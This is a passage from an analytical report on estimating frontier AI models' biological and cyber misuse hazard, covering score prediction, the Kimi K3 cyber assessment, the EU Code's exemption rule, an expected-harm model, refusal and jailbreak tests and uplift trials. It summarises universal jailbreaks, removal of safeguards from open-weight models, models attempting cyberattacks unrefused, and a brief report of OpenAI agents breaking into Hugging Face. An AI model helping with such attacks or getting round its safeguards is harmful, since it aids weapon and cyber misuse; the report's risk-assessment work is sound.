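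It is also unclear why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them. The correlations look the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world, a developer that put no effort into biology would produce a model far below the line, however good it was at coding.

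The article finds a little evidence for the contingent world. General capability explains about half the variance in Epoch AI's data. A second, much weaker pattern combines strong agentic skills with weak vision and mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best are all from Anthropic, and the five that fit it least are all from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a developer's priorities affect its models' mix of strengths and weaknesses.

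### Making the prediction

The biological scores should all come from one evaluator, and so should the general ones. One possible pairing is Epoch AI's general index with the Bio Capabilities Index on the SecureBio dashboard. The procedure is then:

1. Choose models of roughly the same capability as the untested one. Take them from several developers, since five models from one company may share the same peculiarities.
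2. Plot biological score against general score and fit a straight line. If some scores are close to 0% or 100%, fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead, as Epoch AI does to convert its index into expected benchmark scores.
3. Measure how far the tested models lie from the line. The standard deviation of these distances is the residual spread, *s*.
4. Read off the predicted score for the untested model, and give a prediction interval, the range in which a new model's score should usually fall.
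5. Leave out each tested model in turn and predict it from the others. If the real scores often fall outside their intervals, the intervals are too narrow.

The next example uses invented numbers. Ten models have general index values between 25 and 55, with an average of 40, and the fitted line is

VCT score = 5 + 1.0 × index.

The residual spread is 5 points. An untested model with an index of 40 has a predicted score of 45%, and two residual spreads either way give a rough 95% interval of 35 to 55%.

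This is slightly too narrow, because ten models can't fix the line exactly. The full formula for the margin is

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*).

Here *n* is the number of tested models, *x* is the new model's index and *x̄* is the tested models' average index. *S*, which is 1,000 in this example, is the sum of the squared differences between each tested model's index and *x̄*. The multiplier *t* comes from a statistical table and is 2.31 for ten models.

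| Case | Predicted score | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tested models, new model's index 40 | 45% | 33 to 57% |
| Five tested models, new model's index 40 | 45% | 28 to 62% |
| Ten tested models, new model's index 60 | 65% | 51 to 79% |

The model in the last row is stronger than any tested model, so its interval also depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. This is a serious weakness for new flagship models, which are often outside the tested range.

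The interval in the first row lies entirely above the expert baseline of 22.1%, so a reader could fairly say that the untested model would probably beat the median expert on VCT. But the interval can't support a firm ranking against a rival that has scored 52%, because the untested model would have about one chance in nine of scoring higher, even if the rival's score were exact. In a coverage table, the cell should still read "not reported", because nobody has tested the model.

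Anyone can test an open-weight model directly. A score of about 45% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, the same as the residual spread in the example. The 107 text-only questions of the current VCT would therefore be about as informative as the line, without assuming that the model is typical. The two estimates can also be averaged. If the line predicts 45%, the test gives 51% and both have an error of 5 points, the average is 48% with an error of 5/√2 = 3.5 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 55%. The results in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* suggest that a test with carefully chosen questions could be shorter.

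### What moves a model off the line

Developers can lower a model's biological scores by removing dangerous knowledge from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the example of representation misdirection for unlearning, a technique that reduced models' scores on WMDP while largely preserving their general capabilities. Filtering the training data should also lower biological scores relative to general ones, provided the filters remove dangerous biological material. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from Beam's training data, and says that filters for individual harms will come later. Its filtering is therefore no reason to expect Beam to score lower in biology than its general capability predicts.

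*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower benchmark score doesn't show that a method has removed the hazardous capability completely or robustly. If a developer says it filtered biological data but publishes no biological results, it makes sense to extend the lower end of the interval and leave the upper end unchanged.

Extra training on biology raises a model's biological capability above what its general scores predict. This is the most worrying departure from the prediction, because an estimate from general scores would understate the danger. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, so the problem may grow. Such training doesn't always make up for weaker general capability. For example, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained further in biology still did worse than o3. But a stronger model or better data could give a larger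 gain.

Another cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model's safeguards block dangerous questions, the training data will contain few good answers to them. The new model may then match the stronger one on ordinary benchmarks but have much less knowledge of the blocked subjects. Kimi K3, discussed below, is a possible case.

Weak image understanding matters particularly for VCT because about two-thirds of its questions include an image. A model that scored 45% on the text-only questions and 30% on those with images would score about 35% overall, ten points below its text-only score. Epoch AI's second pattern shows that a model can perform well in general but be weak at vision. Fitting a separate line to text-only scores avoids this problem, but that line predicts only the text-only result.

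Refusals can move a model's score away from the fitted line regardless of what the model knows. SecureBio scores GPT-5.2 at 56.2% on World-Class Biology with refusals excluded, but the score would be about 47% if refusals counted as wrong. This nine-point difference is almost twice the residual spread in the example above. Anyone fitting a line should exclude models that refuse a large share of the questions, or plot the full range of possible scores for each.

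### The warning from Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model had strong general scores, and estimating its cyber capability from them would have put it much too close to the leading American models.

The first test was ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an attack on 41 known browser flaws. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the flaws, while the most cyber-capable American models reached it on an average of 20. Overall, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

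The overall scores understate the most important difference between the models. Kimi K3 earned more than 40% of the American models' score without completing a single attack. In biology, too, two models with similar average scores could differ considerably on the questions most relevant to a real weapon, given the difficult tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified.

The second test was the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable ones finished in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 45%, so the completion counts are weaker evidence than the exploit results, where zero successes in 41 attempts make a true rate above about 9% unlikely.

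Kimi K3 could still do harm despite the gap. It beat GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, on both tests, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The assessment was preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

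The Decoder proposes distillation as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so Fable's outputs would contain few good examples of them. This fits the results, but so do other explanations. Moonshot may have put less work into cyber training, or Kimi K3 may be poor at sustaining long tasks of any kind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI says it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stalled in the simulated network because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long task.

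Kimi K3's results give some reason to doubt that blocked answers have left it with a similar gap in biology. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concerns viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. If Kimi K3 had learned mostly from Claude models, and later Claude models refused as often, it should do worst on this test. It scored 60%, one point behind the best of Reflection AI's 13 models. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 64.7% on an earlier release of the test. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% on World-Class Biology and 59.3% on MBCT, compared with 53.2% and 56.2% for GPT-5.5.

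These figures come from two evaluators that used different graders for World-Class Biology, so they can't be used to rank the two models. But a shortfall as large as the one on ExploitBench would probably still be visible. The biology tests measure knowledge rather than the ability to produce a finished piece of work, and the blocked material may matter more for finished work. Reflection AI gives Kimi K3's score on only one agentic task, designing DNA orders that escape screening. Kimi K3 scored 46.2% on it, the highest of the 13 models.

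The case is therefore a warning about the method and provides little evidence about Kimi K3's biological capability. UK AISI states that readers can't infer other capabilities from its cyber tests. Its results also vary within cybersecurity. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, but on the simulated network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 is level with one American model in general capability and a different one in cyber capability. If estimates based on general capability can be this far off in a field with many good tests, an estimate for biology needs a wide margin of error.

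### The EU Code's rule on similar models

The Code of Practice for the EU AI Act gives this kind of inference a legal role. A company that has signed the Code must normally have independent evaluators test its model. It can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it demonstrates that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says that to demonstrate this, the company must show that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks and are similar in other respects, such as architecture. The Code acknowledges that companies usually have this information only about their own models.

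Signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, but the *Overview of the Code of Practice* also exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" from this.

The rule is easiest to justify within one company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the developer demonstrates that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, they need very little further work, so it can focus mostly on Opus. Focusing on the largest model is also a sensible use of outside evaluators' limited time. Estimating a model's capability from a tested sibling is also more reliable than fitting a line through rivals' scores. If a developer's priorities affect all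 its models in the same way, as Epoch AI's second pattern suggests, the sibling's results already reflect those effects.

The rule is much less reliable when the reference model comes from another company, because the developer knows little about how its rival filtered the data or what specialised training it added. Both can make a model's skill in a particular field differ from what its general scores predict. Kimi K3 differed in the reassuring direction, with less cyber skill than its general scores implied. But a model with extra training in biology could match a tested rival on every general benchmark and still be considerably more capable of helping someone make a weapon. Companies rarely have this information about rivals, so requiring it should block most claims based on a rival's model, if the EU AI Office enforces the requirement strictly.

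Small differences could also add up. A model that scores three points higher than its reference on VCT would look similar, because the gap is well within the margin of error. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten releases could add 30 points without an evaluator being able to distinguish any one increase from chance. The AI Office could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that went through a full assessment.

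The publication exemption makes these errors harder to notice. A company's exempt model may have no outside tests and no public summary, so it could look the same in a coverage table as a model nobody has assessed. A developer that claims the exemption should at least name the reference model and publish both models' scores on one biological test. A developer that made both models already has the access it needs to run the test.

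## How safeguards, access and physical barriers change the hazard

Two equally capable models can pose different hazards if they have different safeguards or are available to different people. Anyone trying to misuse either model also needs materials and laboratory skill that no model supplies. Readers judging hazard therefore need to consider how each developer releases its model and how much the model helps in practice.

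### The expected-harm model

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm from the number of attempted attacks per year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the average harm per success (*h*). They multiply the three, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. They then scale it by an exposure factor *s*, which depends on how the developer releases the model:

added harm = *s* × (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀).

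The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. Exposure is 1 for a model that the public can use through an API, which is a connection to the company's servers. Restricting access lowers exposure below 1. Releasing the weights openly can raise it above 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

This example uses invented numbers. Attackers make 50 attempts a year, and each success does 4 units of harm. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is 50 × 0.02 × 4 = 4 units a year.

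1. Model A raises the chance of success to 7%. The expected harm is 14 units, so A adds 10 at an exposure of 1.
2. Model B raises the chance to 5%. The expected harm is 10 units, so B adds 6.
3. A's developer restricts access, giving an exposure of 0.2. A now adds 2 units.
4. B is an open-weight model with an exposure of 2. B adds 12 units.

A is the more capable model, but B adds six times as much harm. B adds more harm than A whenever its exposure is more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times A's. This break-even ratio is useful even when the exposures are unknown, because it's easier to judge whether one model is at least 1.7 times as exposed as another than to estimate each exposure.

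The published exposure values are guesses. Anterola and colleagues offer them for cyberattacks only, and describe them as uncited priors that somebody still has to check against measurements:

| How the developer releases the model | Exposure to low-skilled attackers | Exposure to state-level attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
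| API for vetted users | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 |

Different guesses could easily change a verdict. If A had an exposure of 0.6 and B's open weights counted no more than a public API, each model would add 6 units.

The row for vetted users varies most because a beginner rarely gets through an identity check, while a government can pose as a legitimate customer. In biology, too, vetting would probably be very effective against the novices in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1, and less effective against the expert-backed teams in CB-2.

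The exposure factor is itself made up of five parts:

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*.

*A* is attackers' access to the model, *C* is the capability they can still use despite the safeguards, *T* is the amount of work they can do, *D* is the chance that nobody detects them, and *L* is leakage, such as theft of the model. Suppose the first four are 0.05, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and leakage is 0.01 (again invented). The product of the first four is 0.01, and adding leakage gives an exposure of 0.02. Halving attackers' access would reduce exposure only to 0.015, because leakage would stay the same. A developer with excellent filters and poor security may therefore be less protected than its refusal rate suggests.

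The paper's central estimate is that a model with the cyber capability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year in harm through a public API, $39 billion with safety filters and $0.3 billion with access limited to vetted users. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require limiting exposure to about 1.5%. These figures depend on guessed exposures and on an estimate of current cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out any benefit to defenders. For example, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

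Nobody can yet do this calculation for biology because even the chance of success is unmeasured. Anterola and colleagues set no biological minimum for the same reason. The formula still helps in judging a claim that one model is more hazardous than another. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to say whether the first model would lead to more attempts, more successes, worse outcomes or wider exposure.

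### What tests of safeguards have found

CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to the public versions of GLM-5.2, American models and other Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 answered many more questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

According to The Next Web, which relays TechCrunch's account, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 would rank as slightly less dangerous than Opus 4.7 on capability alone, but it looks more hazardous once refusals are counted, at least when both models are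 used as released.

CAISI and SaferAI seem to disagree about whether GLM-5.2 refuses anything because they gave it different requests. In CAISI's own tests, the model refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber questions but none of the ten long tasks on building exploits. SaferAI's finding that the model refused nothing therefore applies only to SaferAI's tasks, and neither evaluator's results give a general refusal rate. Similarly, the unfinished benchmark provides a good deal of evidence about Opus 4.7's safeguards but none about how well the model would have done without them.

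Anthropic, a competitor, has published consistent results for the next version. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3's cyber safeguards usually failed under simulated attack, while Claude's held.

The source of a refusal also matters, because a provider's safeguards would no longer apply if someone stole the model's parameters. *CyberDualEval* (2026) separates a model's own refusals from those of its provider, which may filter a request or send it to a different model. For the closed models, 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%) came from the provider. The models might have refused these requests themselves, but a filter that stops a request early gives them no chance to do so. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, so it may have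 done a good deal of work first.

In one of the study's comparisons, the three open-weight models had the highest scores for both safe usefulness and threat. A model that complies readily is more convenient for both defenders and attackers. All ten refusals recorded for Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the company hosting it, not from the model, so someone running a private copy would not have encountered them.

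### Why refusals on open weights give only a lower bound

Counting how many dangerous questions an open-weight model answers measures how much a person can get just by asking. Someone who has the model's parameters can also alter it until it stops refusing, so the potential for misuse is at least as large as the test found and may be much larger. For this reason, CAISI calls its safeguard results for such models a lower bound. The same limitation applies to refusal tests of other open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

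In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capability in biochemistry and cybersecurity, and the increase was greater for larger models. That makes sense, since small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to hide. The models are old, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, refusal tests underestimate hazard most for the strongest open-weight models.

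The capability score with safeguards removed is the right figure for an attacker willing to modify the model. The refusal rate still matters for people who would give up after a refusal, or who use the model through a host that adds filters. Hardware also limits some users. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, which few novices own, though they could rent them or use somebody else's modified copy. Assuming an exposure of 2 for every kind of attacker is therefore crude, because it could be too high for isolated beginners and too low for organised groups.

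Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", ways of defeating refusals across many requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model's developer can fix such a fault for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

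Exposure can also change within weeks. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A hazard assessment made before the weights came out would have been out of date by September, even though the model's capability was the same. Any statement about hazard therefore needs a date and a description of who could obtain the model then.

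### From test scores to what people can do

The expected-harm model depends on the probability that a person succeeds with an AI model's help. Testing the AI model alone doesn't measure that probability, and the two best-known studies of novices suggest different answers.

The non-profit Active Site ran the first randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. It assigned 153 people with minimal experience in biology to work either with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks relevant to producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. People who relied heavily on the models did no better than those who used them sparingly. Participants in both groups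 said YouTube was the most useful resource.

These results are reassuring about an average beginner with the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The percentages imply groups of 77 and 76. For two success rates with *a* successes among *n*₁ people and *b* among *n*₂, an approximate 95% interval for their ratio *R* runs from *R*/*f* to *R* × *f*, where

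*f* = exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)).

1. The ratio is 5.2/6.6 = 0.79, so people with AI completed the sequence about four-fifths as often.
2. The sum under the root is 1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76 = 0.424, and its square root is 0.65.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.28, so *f* is about 3.6.
4. The interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8.

The trial is therefore compatible with models greatly reducing beginners' chances or more than doubling them. Active Site would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial found no significant uplift, but this does not show that there was no uplift.

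In the same article, Luca Righetti, a senior author, thinks the fact that some novices produced a virus should not be dismissed, whichever group they were in. It means that the chance of success without AI isn't zero even for beginners, at least with a harmless virus and a laboratory provided.

The second study, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI and elsewhere, gave novices biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. With help from models, the novices scored 27.7% on VCT, where expert virologists average 22.1%. This study found expert-level performance where the first found no clear benefit. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation than progress between model generations, because both studies used models from about the same time. In a laboratory, beginners have no written question describing what went wrong, and they have to carry out the remedy by hand.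 YouTube's popularity with the laboratory participants suggests that they needed to see techniques, not just read about them.

The computer-based study shows uplift only in solving problems on paper, and some of its questions had leaked online. We can't tell from either study how much a current model would help. Torres says newer models seem less likely to generate plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Active Site has planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

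Help for people with training may be a greater concern. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its models helped PhD-level biologists work much faster and write better protocols than biologists with only the internet, although every protocol had errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. That difficulty is less of a safeguard against experts, who can catch many of the errors and keep the good advice. A trial of novices is therefore weak evidence for thresholds about expert teams, even though it is good evidence for thresholds about novices.

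### Physical barriers

A biological attack requires success at several stages, from planning through obtaining materials and laboratory work to delivery. If every stage is necessary, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each one, given success so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, 20% of getting the materials, 10% of completing the laboratory work and 10% of delivering the result. The overall chance is

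0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A model that made every plan perfect would raise the overall chance of success to 0.2%, the most that better planning could achieve. If the model also raised the chance of completing the laboratory work from 10% to 30%, the overall chance would reach 0.6%. Help at any one stage can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by that stage's starting probability, so help with the difficult later stages can raise it much more than help with planning.

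The main argument for thinking that high scores on written tests overstate the danger is that hands-on skill and physical obstacles still limit the later stages. Anterola and colleagues make this argument, and place the benefits of language models mostly at the planning stage, where tests are close to saturation. Most existing tests concentrate on planning and laboratory troubleshooting. None of the indicators they reviewed measures delivery specifically, so a low estimate for that stage is based on judgement, not on a test that models have failed.

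The simple product can also be too optimistic, because some stages offer more than one route to the same end. Two independent routes that each work 20% of the time give a 36% chance that at least one works, which in the example would raise the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.18%. Experts disagree about how far real attackers could switch routes, which probably depends on the attackers' resources.

The strongest reply to the argument is that the barriers are weakening. Anterola and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, which automates the design of gene-editing experiments for people without expertise, and LabOS, which connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so that the agents can assist with laboratory work as it happens. The Virtual Lab, an AI system, designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19, and its developers confirmed the designs by experiment. Anterola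 and colleagues also cite Brent and McKelvey, who dispute that hands-on knowledge is as strong a barrier as people assume.

All of this shows progress in particular tasks, most of them beneficial, but none of it demonstrates a complete path to a weapon. A system built for a well-equipped laboratory may also do little for a beginner without one, as the Active Site trial suggests. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start running specialised biological software for users and explaining the results in ordinary language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. That would let many more people use tools that now need an expert. The physical barriers are a good reason for a lower estimate of the hazard today, but the estimate needs revisiting as laboratory automation improves.

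Better trials can't remove all of this uncertainty. The Hindustan Times notes that developing the components of a real weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers can test harmless substitutes and separate steps, but they have to estimate the rest.

### The number of people who would try

Lack of motive also limits the hazard by reducing the number of attempts. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Yet the country's deadliest biological attack in modern times is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skill doesn't necessarily make a person want to use it.

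This record is good evidence that skilled people rarely want to carry out such attacks. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if people who already have the motive gained the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about this group, which he thinks may be large. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had the motive but fell short for practical reasons. It killed 14 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and could have killed hundreds if it had worked out how to release the weapon as planned. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says this operational side of an attack is less well understood than laboratory work. A model that scored poorly on virology could still help with the operational side.

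The number of motivated people often matters less when comparing two models, though, because it doesn't affect their ranking if it is the same for both. It can affect the ranking when one model reaches a much larger or less supervised group of users, but the exposure factor should already reflect that difference.

### Marginal risk when other models are available

The expected-harm model compares a world with AI to one without it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a different baseline, one that includes the models already available. Suppose that model B from the earlier example is already free to download, and model A's developer plans to release A at an exposure of 0.2. Everyone who can get A can also get B. At equal exposure, A adds 4 units more than B, so releasing A adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units, compared with 2 units if B were unavailable.

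This argument supports Reflection AI's "Limited" rating for Beam, which covers chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control as well as biological weapons. The rating compares Beam with other open models, and nobody can withdraw the copies of those models that people have downloaded, so the baseline will remain even if Beam turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

The comparison should use models with their safeguards removed, since attackers can remove them from any of the models. If a new model seems no more dangerous than its rivals only because it refuses more often, its marginal risk may be higher than it looks. The developer also has to compare the models on the kinds of help that matter, because a new model that matches a rival's virology score may still add help at another stage.

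A closed model's safeguards hold back a capability only until an open-weight model reaches the same level, so they don't justify complacency. The UK AI Security Institute treats the interval as time for defenders to act before current frontier cyber capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. By its measurements, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was roughly four to seven months behind the closed models it matched in cyber work. There is no similar measurement for biology, where useful defences, such as better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine development, may take longer than that to build.

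### A proposed standard for biological safeguards

Most of the exposure factor could be measured if developers reported on their safeguards in the same way. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for this, under four principles:

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with refusals of harmless requests, and report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do |
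| Deployment | Report on each major version of the product, not once for the model |
| Change over time | Say how safeguards will strengthen as biological uplift increases, and how new findings will lead to reassessment |
| Legitimate science | Offer access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where the model has fewer restrictions |

Reporting each product separately would show differences in safeguards that a single system card hides. GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, refuses less than GPT-6 Astra, so the two need separate exposure estimates. Counting refusals of harmless requests is just as important, because a model that refused every biology question would otherwise get a perfect safeguard score while being useless to a hospital laboratory.

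Shared benchmarks of this kind now exist. *BioTIER* (2026), which SecureBio and Reflection AI already use, tests refusals in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) combines a model's performance and alignment in one paired measure across 107 evaluations. Its developers have published only two example evaluations and restrict access to the full set. That protects the test from leaks and misuse, but outsiders will need permission to check a company's result.

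A benchmark of refusals covers only part of the protection. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on the model and largely miss access controls and monitoring after release. In the formula for exposure, these evaluations provide some information about how much capability an attacker can still use, but little about who gets access or whether anyone notices misuse. GovAI sketches how evaluators could combine results from all these layers into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a particular kind of attacker. A product might then be rated as adequately protected against a lone novice but not against a well-funded team, which is more informative than calling it safe.

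The levels are still preliminary, and open-weight models would be hard to fit into them. Their developers can report refusal rates and how easily people can remove the safeguards, but they can't monitor downloaded copies or strengthen the safeguards on them. A strict version of the standard would have to give most open-weight models the lowest level, however well they refuse harmful requests. Whether that level is acceptable would then depend on what the model can do without safeguards.

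## A worked comparison of Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5

Newer models, including Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, have replaced all three, but the older models are still a good example because the evidence about them is uneven, as is typical. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, while Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. In April 2026, independent researchers tested all three models together.

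This section compares Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which was the most hazardous in biology in spring 2026. The comparison cannot cover chemistry because Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI used its biological tests as indicators for both fields.

### What the developers tested

Moonshot's row in the coverage table is empty, so everything known about Kimi K2.5 has to come from outsiders.

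OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 with four biology tests, all of them sets of questions. OpenAI plots the scores in charts and describes them in the text mainly by comparison with experts:

| OpenAI's test | Questions | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | Above the median expert (22.1%) |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | Below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) |
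| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), not above the consensus (80%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Highest of the models tested, 3 points above GPT-5.1 |

The lead over GPT-5.1 is small for a test of that size, where the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about 11 points unless the models are compared question by question. OpenAI's confidence intervals capture only the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions, and the company acknowledges that they can be too narrow on small tests.

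Anthropic reports on ten kinds of biology evaluation for Claude Opus 4.5, including agentic tasks, red-teaming and an uplift trial in which the model fell just short of the twofold uplift that would signal concern. The model scored 73.2% on basic biology data analysis, compared with 62.3% for experts with relevant PhDs. It scored 52.4% on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them. Other results were more reassuring. No model met both main requirements at once in a test of designing DNA orders that escape screening. Opus 4.5 passed the lower threshold on three of six computational tasks related to pathogens, the same three that earlier models had passed.

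Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2% on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 80% as positive evidence of the lower-level capability. These scores need careful interpretation because both reflect the best of five attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model that succeeded on 38% of its attempts at the second task would score about 91%.

Anthropic names a set of questions on biological weapons among its tests but has no results section for it, so that cell is marked "without numbers". The red-teaming cell has the same mark because Anthropic describes what CAISI looked for during at least two or three days of questioning the model, but doesn't separately report what CAISI found.

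### Whether any of the scores match

Two tests appear in both the GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 cards under the same or nearly the same name. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% on VCT in the multiple-response format. The GPT-5.2 card, like the GPT-5.5 card, doesn't make clear which format OpenAI used for its 350 virology questions, so even an exact score read off its chart couldn't be reliably compared with Opus 4.5's.

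After rounding, Anthropic's figure matches the 48% that TakeoverBench lists for Opus 4.5. It is unclear where Anterola and colleagues got their figure of about 38%.

ProtocolQA is no better for comparing the two. Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% on the multiple-choice version, while GPT-5.2 took the written version.

The two companies also tested different kinds of model. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of Opus 4.5, including helpful-only ones, and reported the highest score that any snapshot reached. Picking the best of several runs raises the score slightly through chance alone. If five equally good snapshots each answered 322 questions once, and chance moved each score by 1.6 points, the gain would be about 2 points. The effect of using helpful-only snapshots could be larger, and Anthropic doesn't report it for each test.

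GPT-5.2 still refused some questions when OpenAI tested it, so it scored lower than earlier models on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI reports a score of 83.3% when refusals are counted as correct. Since the unadjusted score was between 63% and 80%, GPT-5.2 must have refused between 3% and 20% of the questions. Whether it beats the expert consensus depends on how those refusals are scored.

So Anthropic's figures are close to an upper bound on what Opus 4.5 can do, while some of OpenAI's are closer to a lower bound for GPT-5.2. Comparing them directly would favour Opus 4.5 by an unknown amount, so the system cards can't be used to rank the models, even on tests with the same name.

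"GPT-5.2" is also the name of a family of models, so a study that gives only that name doesn't specify which one it tested. OpenAI's biology results are for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio measured 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and each refused about 16% of the questions. The test has only 96 questions, so the seven-point gap may be due to chance.

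### What the labels add

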